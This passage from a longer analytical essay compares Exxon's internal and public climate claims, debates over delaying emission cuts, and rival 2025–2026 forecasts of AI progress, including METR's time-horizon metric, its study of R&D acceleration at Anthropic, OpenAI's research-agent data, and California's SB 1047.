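Exxon expressed much more doubt in public. A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of CO₂ would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 graph showed a difference of 1.3°C.

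The most damaging comparison concerns detection. Between 1979 and 1985, company scientists estimated in ten internal reports and one published paper when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, announced that scientists had detected a human influence. In 2004 ExxonMobil still maintained that uncertainty limited anyone's ability to determine the human role, even though the evidence its scientists had predicted had arrived roughly when they expected.

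ExxonMobil and its defenders reject the charge that it misled people. Company scientists published part of the research, so that part was never secret. A chief executive may honestly believe that the science doesn't justify "drastic measures", which is partly a judgement about costs. But that defence doesn't apply to the claim that nobody could tell whether people were warming the planet. The case against the company is weaker for 1988 than for the 2000s, because in 1988 outside experts still disagreed about whether human-caused warming had been detected.

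Supran and colleagues have interests of their own. Two of them have given expert input in lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund partly funded their research. The documents and methods are public, so anyone can check the calculations.

### The economic case for cutting emissions later

Some people who argued for delay accepted the science completely. In 1996 the climate scientist Tom Wigley and the economists Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds published a paper in *Nature* on the cheapest way to stabilise CO₂. They assumed that governments had already agreed on a ceiling, such as 550 parts per million. Different emission paths can lead to the same ceiling, and the three proposed paths that followed business as usual for longer than the IPCC's and then fell more steeply.

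They had four reasons for delaying cuts in emissions. Power stations last for decades, and it is cheaper to replace them when they wear out than to scrap them early. Low-carbon technology should become cheaper. Money not spent on cuts today can earn a return in the meantime. Oceans and plants also have more time to absorb CO₂ released early, so the world can emit slightly more in total.

An invented example shows how strong the financial part of the argument is. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of CO₂ costs $50 today and that the cost falls by 1% a year, to about $37 in 30 years. At a return of 5% a year, less than $9 set aside today would cover that. If the date of the cut makes no difference to the climate, paying $50 now is a poor use of money.

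Wigley, Richels and Edmonds warned that this did not justify doing nothing, because somebody had to develop the cheaper technology and a coal plant built then would still be emitting decades later.

Critics replied that the argument underestimated how slowly economies change. In 1997, also in *Nature*, Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade argued that early cuts were worth more when a model included this inertia and the uncertainty about the right ceiling. If the ceiling turns out to be lower than people expected, those who have waited must cut emissions very quickly.

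In another invented example, a country has to reduce its annual emissions by 40 units within 40 years, and the cost each year is the square of that year's reduction. If it starts now, it cuts 1 unit a year at a total cost of 40. If it waits 20 years, it has to cut 2 units a year, which costs 4 a year for 20 years, or 80 in total. However, the later costs count for less today.

| Annual return on money | Cost today of starting now | Cost today of waiting 20 years |
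|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| 5% | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| 6% | 15.0 | 14.3 |

Starting now is cheaper at 5%, and waiting is cheaper at 6%. The example leaves out the extra CO₂ the country releases while it waits, which would favour starting now, and the chance that the cuts will prove unnecessary, which would favour waiting.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider and the economist Lawrence Goulder also replied that most of the cuts could be delayed without delaying the policy. Companies develop low-carbon technology faster if they expect to profit from it, so a carbon tax could be worth introducing immediately even if most of the reductions came later.

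It would have been a mistake to dismiss the 1996 paper as industry propaganda because Richels worked for a research institute that electricity companies funded. The paper stated its assumptions, so critics could change the ones they disliked and show how the answer changed. The two sides disagreed mainly about the return on investment, how fast economies can change and what causes technical progress, all of which researchers can study. No one had to pretend that the climate science was weaker than it was.

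### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for emissions up to 2100. They described worlds with different populations, economies and technologies, and the IPCC deliberately gave none of them a probability. The range of scenarios, combined with uncertainty about the climate itself, produced projections of between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming by the end of the century.

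Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if the experts wouldn't estimate this, people who knew less would. Some would treat all the scenarios as equally likely, and others would pick the one they preferred.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, defended the IPCC's decision. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of a natural event from repeated observations, but the world's economy will develop only once, and its path depends on people's choices. Any probabilities would be opinions that looked like measurements, and they might lead governments to ignore possible futures.

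Both had a point. In an invented example, six scenarios lead to warming of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5°C, and people agree that anything above 3.5°C is dangerous. Someone who weights the scenarios equally puts the chance of danger at 2 in 6, or 33%. Someone who gives the two hottest scenarios 2% each gets 4%, and someone who gives them 30% each gets 60%. All three can cite the same official document. If the threshold for acting is 11%, as in the earlier model, the choice of weights decides the policy, and nobody has to defend that choice in public. But equal weights are also a choice. If the experts had written two more hot scenarios, the first person's estimate would have risen to 50% without any new evidence.

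Schneider was right that somebody would supply the missing probabilities. In the same year, Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C.

Nordhaus and Yohe anticipated this dispute in 1983. They complained that readers of earlier studies could not tell whether a "high" scenario had a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. They wrote that considering a path without judging its likelihood was "a formula for frustration, leading to endless arguments". They also admitted that their own odds were judgements and could be quite far from what a more thorough study would find. That warning partly answers Grübler and Nakicenovic's worry, as long as it is reported alongside the odds.

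Scenarios without assigned probabilities can still help people compare measures, as the range of growth rates did in the ozone negotiations. But judging whether a measure is worth its cost requires at least a rough estimate of how likely each scenario is.

### How to tell the two kinds of doubt apart

A person's financial interest is a reason to look more closely at their argument, but little more. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, yet the case for limits was sound. Three questions are more useful than who stands to gain.

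When internal documents exist, the most convincing test of honest uncertainty is whether an organisation's private analysis matches its public claims. Yeaman's memo and Exxon's projections both contradicted what their companies said in public. Bonneville also failed this test in 1976, when it held back a study on cheap conservation while pressing utilities to sign up for nuclear plants. Its conduct shows that people can also hide uncertainty to speed up a decision. The documents usually emerge too late to be useful. Yeaman's memo took about 30 years to become public, and journalists uncovered Exxon's early documents only in 2015. A government that wants to apply the test in time has to require disclosure or protect employees who speak out. It should also expect some harmless mismatches, because scientists in the same company often disagree, and one memo expressing concern doesn't establish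 what the company believed.

**Can they name any evidence that would change their position?** Anyone can ask this straight away. The case for delay in the 1996 paper would have been weaker if the return on money had been lower or the economy more sluggish. Panzer's "holding strategy" called for research without specifying what result would be enough. Writing the answer down with a date helps people notice if the standard moves once the evidence arrives. An honest sceptic may be unable to name a single decisive observation, but should at least be able to say what would make the risk seem more likely. People who want immediate action should likewise be able to say what would persuade them to relax or repeal a rule.

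**Could the proposed research settle the question?** A serious proposal identifies the uncertainty that matters most to the decision and lets people with no stake in the result choose the studies. Nordhaus and Yohe calculated how much each of their ten unknowns contributed to the uncertainty about CO₂ in 2100. The ease of replacing fossil fuels with other energy contributed most, while the total amount of fossil fuel in the ground, which people had argued about for years, contributed little. They added that money may be better spent on a smaller uncertainty if it is easier to reduce. When lawyers pick the projects, or when nobody can say which result would affect the decision, the research is more likely to be a way of delaying it.

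These questions help readers judge the people arguing, but they can't show how large the risk is. Someone who fails all three may still have found a real flaw in a forecast, and an honest expert who passes them may be wrong about the future.

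## The rival forecasts of AI progress, 2025–2026

Most of the best-known AI forecasters publish their methods, and several have changed their predicted dates in response to new evidence, but their forecasts still differ by decades. In November 2026, two reports from inside leading AI companies gave some support to both fast and slow forecasts.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. One of the scenario's writers summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. An *intelligence explosion* follows, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems do the research that improves them.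 AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and far exceeds it by early 2028.

The forecast depends on a feedback loop. Much of AI research consists of writing and running code. If AI does that work faster, researchers produce a better AI sooner, which then speeds up the next round. An AI company doesn't have to wait for others to adopt the technology, because its own researchers can use a new model as soon as it exists. AI's coding ability had been rising for years by April 2025, so it was defensible to extend the trend and ask what would happen if AI began to speed up its own development.

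Kokotajlo also had a good record. In 2021 he wrote a post that described the next five years of AI fairly accurately, though he dated American restrictions on chip exports to China well over a year too late and predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never appeared. One success is weak evidence of skill, since many people made forecasts in 2021 and most of those forecasts have been forgotten.

The title caused some confusion. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, was 2028. A median often falls later than the most likely year, because the remaining probability trails off over decades.

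In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, separate four steps that other forecasters often combine: inventing an AI method, building a useful product with it, getting people to adopt the product, and reorganising work around it. Each step has its own speed limit. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors saw large gains only decades later, after redesigning their factories. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, because users and regulators demand more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They base this forecast on what happened with earlier technologies of similar importance, which is also a defensible method.

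The two teams disagree most about whether similar obstacles slow AI research itself. Slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence on this question, because AI companies are unusually willing to use their own products. But researchers also need time and computers to run experiments, which faster coding does not provide.

In November 2025, members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, which might not happen this decade, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. They expected AI to reach the maximum score on most existing tests soon and still fail at some mundane tasks. They also agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably do what its designers intend, and that governments needed more expertise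 and more information from AI companies.

This agreement makes some popular evidence less useful for choosing between the forecasts. Neither a record test score nor a failure at a simple task can show which team is right if both teams expected it. Faster research inside an AI company would be more informative, because only one forecast depends on it.

### The expert panel, and what disagreement implies

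Panels of experts tend to give later dates than *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned its panel in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

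People who quote the 2050 date tend to leave out its condition, which is that AGI arrives at all. If AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and an even chance of coming by 2050 if it does, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.) The typical expert would therefore put the even-odds date some years after 2050. The panel answered before the reports of November 2026, and the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

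Toby Ord argues more generally in *Broad Timelines* that if informed people keep disagreeing after seeing the same data and hearing each other's arguments, nobody has good grounds for confidence in a narrow range of dates. He thinks each of them should adopt a broad distribution, with substantial probability on both early and late arrival.

If one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives it 10%, an outsider with no reason to trust one more than the other might settle on 35%. Someone who trusts the first three times as much would say 47.5%, and someone who trusts the second three times as much would say 22.5%. At any of these probabilities, ignoring AGI by 2030 or treating it as settled would be unjustified. The weakness of averaging is that someone has to decide whose opinion counts as informed, and adding more people from one camp shifts the average without any new evidence.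 A broad distribution is also harder to prove wrong than a narrow one, so its author deserves less credit if it holds up.

### How METR's time horizon works

Much of the dispute concerns METR's time horizon. Companies must keep replacing AI tests because models' scores approach 100%, and results from an old test are a poor guide to performance on a new one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR addressed this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale according to how long they take a skilled person. The 2025 version used 170 tasks, which took people from seconds to eight hours, and covered 13 models from GPT-2 onwards, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025).

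METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b\,\log_2(t/h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $p$ is the model's chance of completing it, and $b$ sets how quickly that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon, measured in human working time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes, and it cannot necessarily replace a person for five hours.

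The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A curve through those two points has a $b$ of about 0.4 and puts the 90% horizon at about seven minutes. People can therefore use the same curve to argue that AI is powerful, by quoting nearly five hours, or that it is unreliable, by quoting seven minutes.

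The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and applies METR's two fitted doubling times, which are 89 days for the data since 2024 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. The last row assumes that a future model's curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) at 50% success | 3.4 | 10 months | 1.8 years |
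| A working year (2,000 hours) at 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| A working year at 80% success | 10.4 | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An error in the starting point matters less than choosing the wrong trend. If the true value today were 8 hours, each date would come one doubling later, which is three months on the fast trend and six and a half on the slow one. Choosing the wrong trend moves the date for a working year by two years. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, plots a third possibility, in which the fast trend slows back to a doubling every seven months by the end of 2026.

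Progress could also accelerate, as it would under a feedback loop. Suppose the first doubling takes 196 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 2.8 years, compared with nearly 3.8 at a constant pace. The entire infinite series of doublings takes only 1,960 days, or 5.4 years, after which the formula gives an infinite horizon, which no real system reaches. A forecaster who uses such a curve has to use judgement to say where it stops applying, because no data exist for that part of the curve.

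METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, which involves vague instructions and coordination with other people. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the study provided little evidence about AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The time horizon describes finished models. In the second half of 2026, METR looked for the feedback loop directly. Four of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 members of staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Zvi, quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.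 (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its own successors.)

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Even without further acceleration, progress that would have taken four years at the old rate would take 3.1 years at 1.3 times that rate, two years at twice the rate, and 1.3 years at three times the rate.

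The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by expanding its training compute faster.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration, though METR called the figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, other causes supply 20% of the added speed, so without AI the company would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. People still directed the research and AI helped mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs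 that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey, and said it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

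Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, a company could still be developing models only about twice as fast. Suppose half of development time goes into work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half into things it can't speed up, such as waiting for a long training run. The total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, so development is about 1.85 times as fast. If AI made the first half instantaneous, development would still be only twice as fast. Whether AI progress can keep accelerating itself therefore depends on the work that AI doesn't yet speed up.

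METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident in this finding.

#### The case against relying on it

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

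McCandlish's reason is plausible, but readers have to take the central estimate largely on trust. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wanted far more concrete evidence, and better evidence. The magazine also examined METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can only work inside them with their permission. It disclosed that one of the report's authors had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down.

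METR also contradicted its host, finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's interests were mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress, but its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. Later reports may be easier to check, because under a separate agreement from October, METR may publish assessments with much narrower redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

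The estimate also depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. Zvi concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with Claude Mythos being a single jump and the underlying pace hardly changing. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR arrived at its higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models. METR said it might also have overestimated the acceleration because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It could also have underestimated future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

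### OpenAI's smaller number

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often the company's agents completed real research tasks by themselves, grouped by how long OpenAI estimated a person would need. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a model's training, 35% when launching a training run, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

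OpenAI's researchers valued the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. When asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, researchers gave median answers of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Heavy use is consistent with faster research but is not a measure of it. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work the agents appeared to have finished could contain mistakes that people then had to correct.

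*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch index. Epoch's estimate for leading models since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The ratio of the two rates, 1.17, is the figure most comparable to METR's, and it is below the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Most staff who worked on OpenAI's two latest models credited people with the core ideas, though some who worked on the earliest stage of training said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

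OpenAI's study has weaknesses too. OpenAI measured itself, and it compared its recent progress with an industry trend instead of its own past. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. Success rose without any improvement in the models if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, but the figures understate the improvement if researchers started giving agents harder tasks. Mother Jones judged, however, that OpenAI had released richer data than METR could, so outsiders can at least debate the data.

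#### Real work compared with test scores

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the workplace figures to argue against the forecasts of fast progress. He argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, the length of task AI completes 80% of the time, grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implies.

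A rough calculation from OpenAI's published figures supports Naam on the length of the time horizon, but the results on growth are mixed. Assuming task lengths of three hours and six hours for the two groups, the type of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. Both are far below the 16 hours that METR's tests can measure. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, equivalent to doubling every five months, a rate between METR's two trends. The 80% horizon on the same curves hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to about 17.

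The 80% figures are less certain because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, the same few numbers can support both the claim that AI is improving about as fast as the tests suggest and the claim that it is barely becoming more reliable. Which conclusion matters more depends on the use, since a 50% success rate helps a researcher who can discard failed attempts but not a hospital.

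#### Can both reports be right?

The companies may have progressed differently. Suppose that, on a common scale, Anthropic's yearly gain rose from 8 points to 16, while OpenAI's rose from 14 to 16.4. Anthropic would have doubled its pace and OpenAI's would have barely changed, yet both would now be improving at nearly the same rate. The Anthropic figures are invented, and the two companies' indices are not directly comparable, but METR's remark that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow fits this explanation.

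The periods also differ. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the spread of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The trend that OpenAI used, from the research organisation Epoch AI, starts in late 2024, when these models were arriving. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. The best fit was one steady trend for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. A baseline that includes older models will therefore make recent progress look more like an acceleration.

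The forecast depends on whether the acceleration comes from a new method, which can raise the pace of progress once and leave it there, or from a feedback loop, which keeps raising it. The two look much alike after only a year. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which suggests a feedback loop, but this is the part of its argument that outsiders are least able to check.

Lower estimates existed before either report. *My picture of the present in AI*, from spring 2026, estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Engineering is only part of research, so overall progress would have sped up by less.

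By early December, according to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had proposed another measure and published it over time, the *perplexity* of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Its advantage over success rates is that it doesn't depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. However, a given fall in perplexity doesn't correspond directly to a new ability, so the measure would help show whether progress is speeding up but not how close AGI is.

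### Later, then earlier again

The *AI 2027* team has revised its dates in both directions. By November 2025 Kokotajlo thought progress was running somewhat behind the scenario, and his estimate was around 2030. That December the team released a new model that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than its first model had. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates earlier, as METR's time horizon was now doubling about every four months.

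The METR report caused the largest change. Eli Lifland, a team member, moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that could take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi quotes the team's joint forecast that this AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and that AI that could automate all white-collar work had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The team calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration was five months ahead of the original scenario.

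Forecasters should revise their predictions when surprising evidence arrives, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported. But they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to move their predicted date earlier next year, they should move it now. The team's forecast moved later and then earlier, which fits this standard better than a steady slide in one direction would.

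There is also a limit to how much a sound forecast should swing on average. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and updates consistently until the outcome is known, the squared changes will add up to $p(1-p)$ on average. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.21. If the forecast drops from 30% to 10% and then rises to 50%, the squared changes already add up to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, and the final move to 0 or 100% will add another 0.25. One such path could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose forecasts regularly swing this much is overreacting to the news.

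The team's published medians are not enough to run this test, partly because a median can exaggerate a change of mind. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 45% chance by the end of 2027, another 2% in each of the next three years, and the rest later. The median is 2030. If new evidence leads the forecaster to move 6 percentage points from after 2030 to before the end of 2027, the median jumps to 2027, even though the chance of the event by the end of that year has risen only from 45% to 51%.

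Zvi thinks some people overreacted to METR but should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had already been describing the same acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

The revisions look to me more like responses to evidence than carelessness, because the team said what had changed its mind and by how much. But they were too large for a legislature to follow, since a law that takes 18 months to come into force cannot be redesigned each time its drafters' preferred forecast moves by three years. The last revision also rested mainly on a report whose best evidence remains secret, so others cannot easily judge whether it was the right size.

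### What each method can show

No forecasting method has resolved the disagreement that Sarma and colleagues describe in their RAND review. Extending a trend is transparent and easy to check, but it only works while the causes of the trend persist. A total's growth can also accelerate while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth accelerated as Anthropic's share of the total rose. In a hypothetical example, one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year, while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40 to 190 to 1,270, so its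 annual growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 to 6.7.

Unlike a simple trend line, models of the research process can represent a feedback loop. But they need numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how much faster research goes when coding takes no time but experiments still do. Their main use is to show which assumption the result depends on. In the example of the company that cannot speed up half its work, the result depends almost entirely on that half.

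Surveys and expert panels record what informed people believe and how widely they differ. Pooling their answers does not supply knowledge that none of them has, and small changes in wording can affect the answers more than the evidence does, as in the survey where forecasts for two similar-sounding targets were 69 years apart. A scenario like *AI 2027* describes a chain of events in enough detail for critics to challenge each step, but that detail can also make the scenario seem more probable than it is. If five steps each have an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole chain has about a 33% chance.

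Track records normally help in choosing between forecasting methods, but no method can have one for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once. Forecasters can be scored on nearer questions, such as next year's time horizon, and several did badly on these in 2026 because they underestimated progress. This is only a modest reason to discount their cautious long-range forecasts, because skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting the economy.

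### When a forecast changes what it predicts

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. A forecast of AI progress reaches the people who decide how fast AI progresses.

Some effects of a forecast make it more likely to come true. Investors who expect AGI soon pay for more computing power, which brings AGI closer. Companies and governments that expect a rival to build it first may hurry. A forecast can also become a target. OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it will presumably put money and staff into meeting that date. The evidence behind a forecast can also speed up progress, if McCandlish is right that competitors would copy whatever made Anthropic faster.

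A forecast can also make its own prediction less likely to come true. The *AI 2027* team published its November dates together with a call to pause or slow the most advanced AI development. If people heed that call, the superhuman AI researcher will not arrive in 2027, and the forecast will look wrong because its warning worked.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by a given date without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. Suppose also that higher forecasts cause more alarm, so that the chance of a slowdown equals the published forecast. If the published forecast is 60%, the true chance is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%, so the forecast is much too high. Publishing 36% instead makes a slowdown less likely, which raises the true chance to about 46%. Only a forecast of about 43% is accurate, because it produces a 43% chance of a slowdown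 and therefore a 43% chance of the event.

No forecaster knows how the public will react precisely enough to find that number. A more practical option is to publish two forecasts, one that assumes companies and governments will slow down and one that assumes they won't. The *AI 2027* team's November forecast covers only the second case. If a slowdown happens, nobody will find out whether that forecast was right, just as the Montreal Protocol left the growth rates from Rome untested.

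## California: how much evidence a law on future AI should need

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models, arguing in part that it did not rest on an analysis of where AI was heading. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill, although forecasters were no closer to agreeing on the pace of AI progress.

### What SB 1047 would have required

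Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm". In AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, the term includes mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

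Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and would have been barred from releasing it if the risk was "unreasonable". Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

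The Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, among the bill's supporters.

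Some opponents disputed the evidence. In a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Others objected to a state making the rules at all, an objection that no forecast of AI progress would have answered. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* reports that OpenAI argued that rules for the most advanced models should be federal. A business coalition made a similar case in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said amendments could not fix it.

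### What the governor asked for

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not say what finding, such as a particular rate of improvement, would justify a law. He may have wanted a measurement of past progress, a forecast, or both. METR's time horizon, now the best-known measurement of AI progress, did not exist yet, and it has not settled the argument since.

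SB 1047 depended less on a forecast than Newsom suggested in his veto message. It would have banned a model's release only if the model posed an unreasonable risk, which its developer would have had to judge when the model was ready. If AI had progressed slowly, the ban might never have stopped a release. The bill did depend on the assumption that dangerous models would be large and expensive. Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of how people used it.

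Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while legislators could still amend the bill.

### What the expert group concluded

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that Li had criticised the bill. She led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

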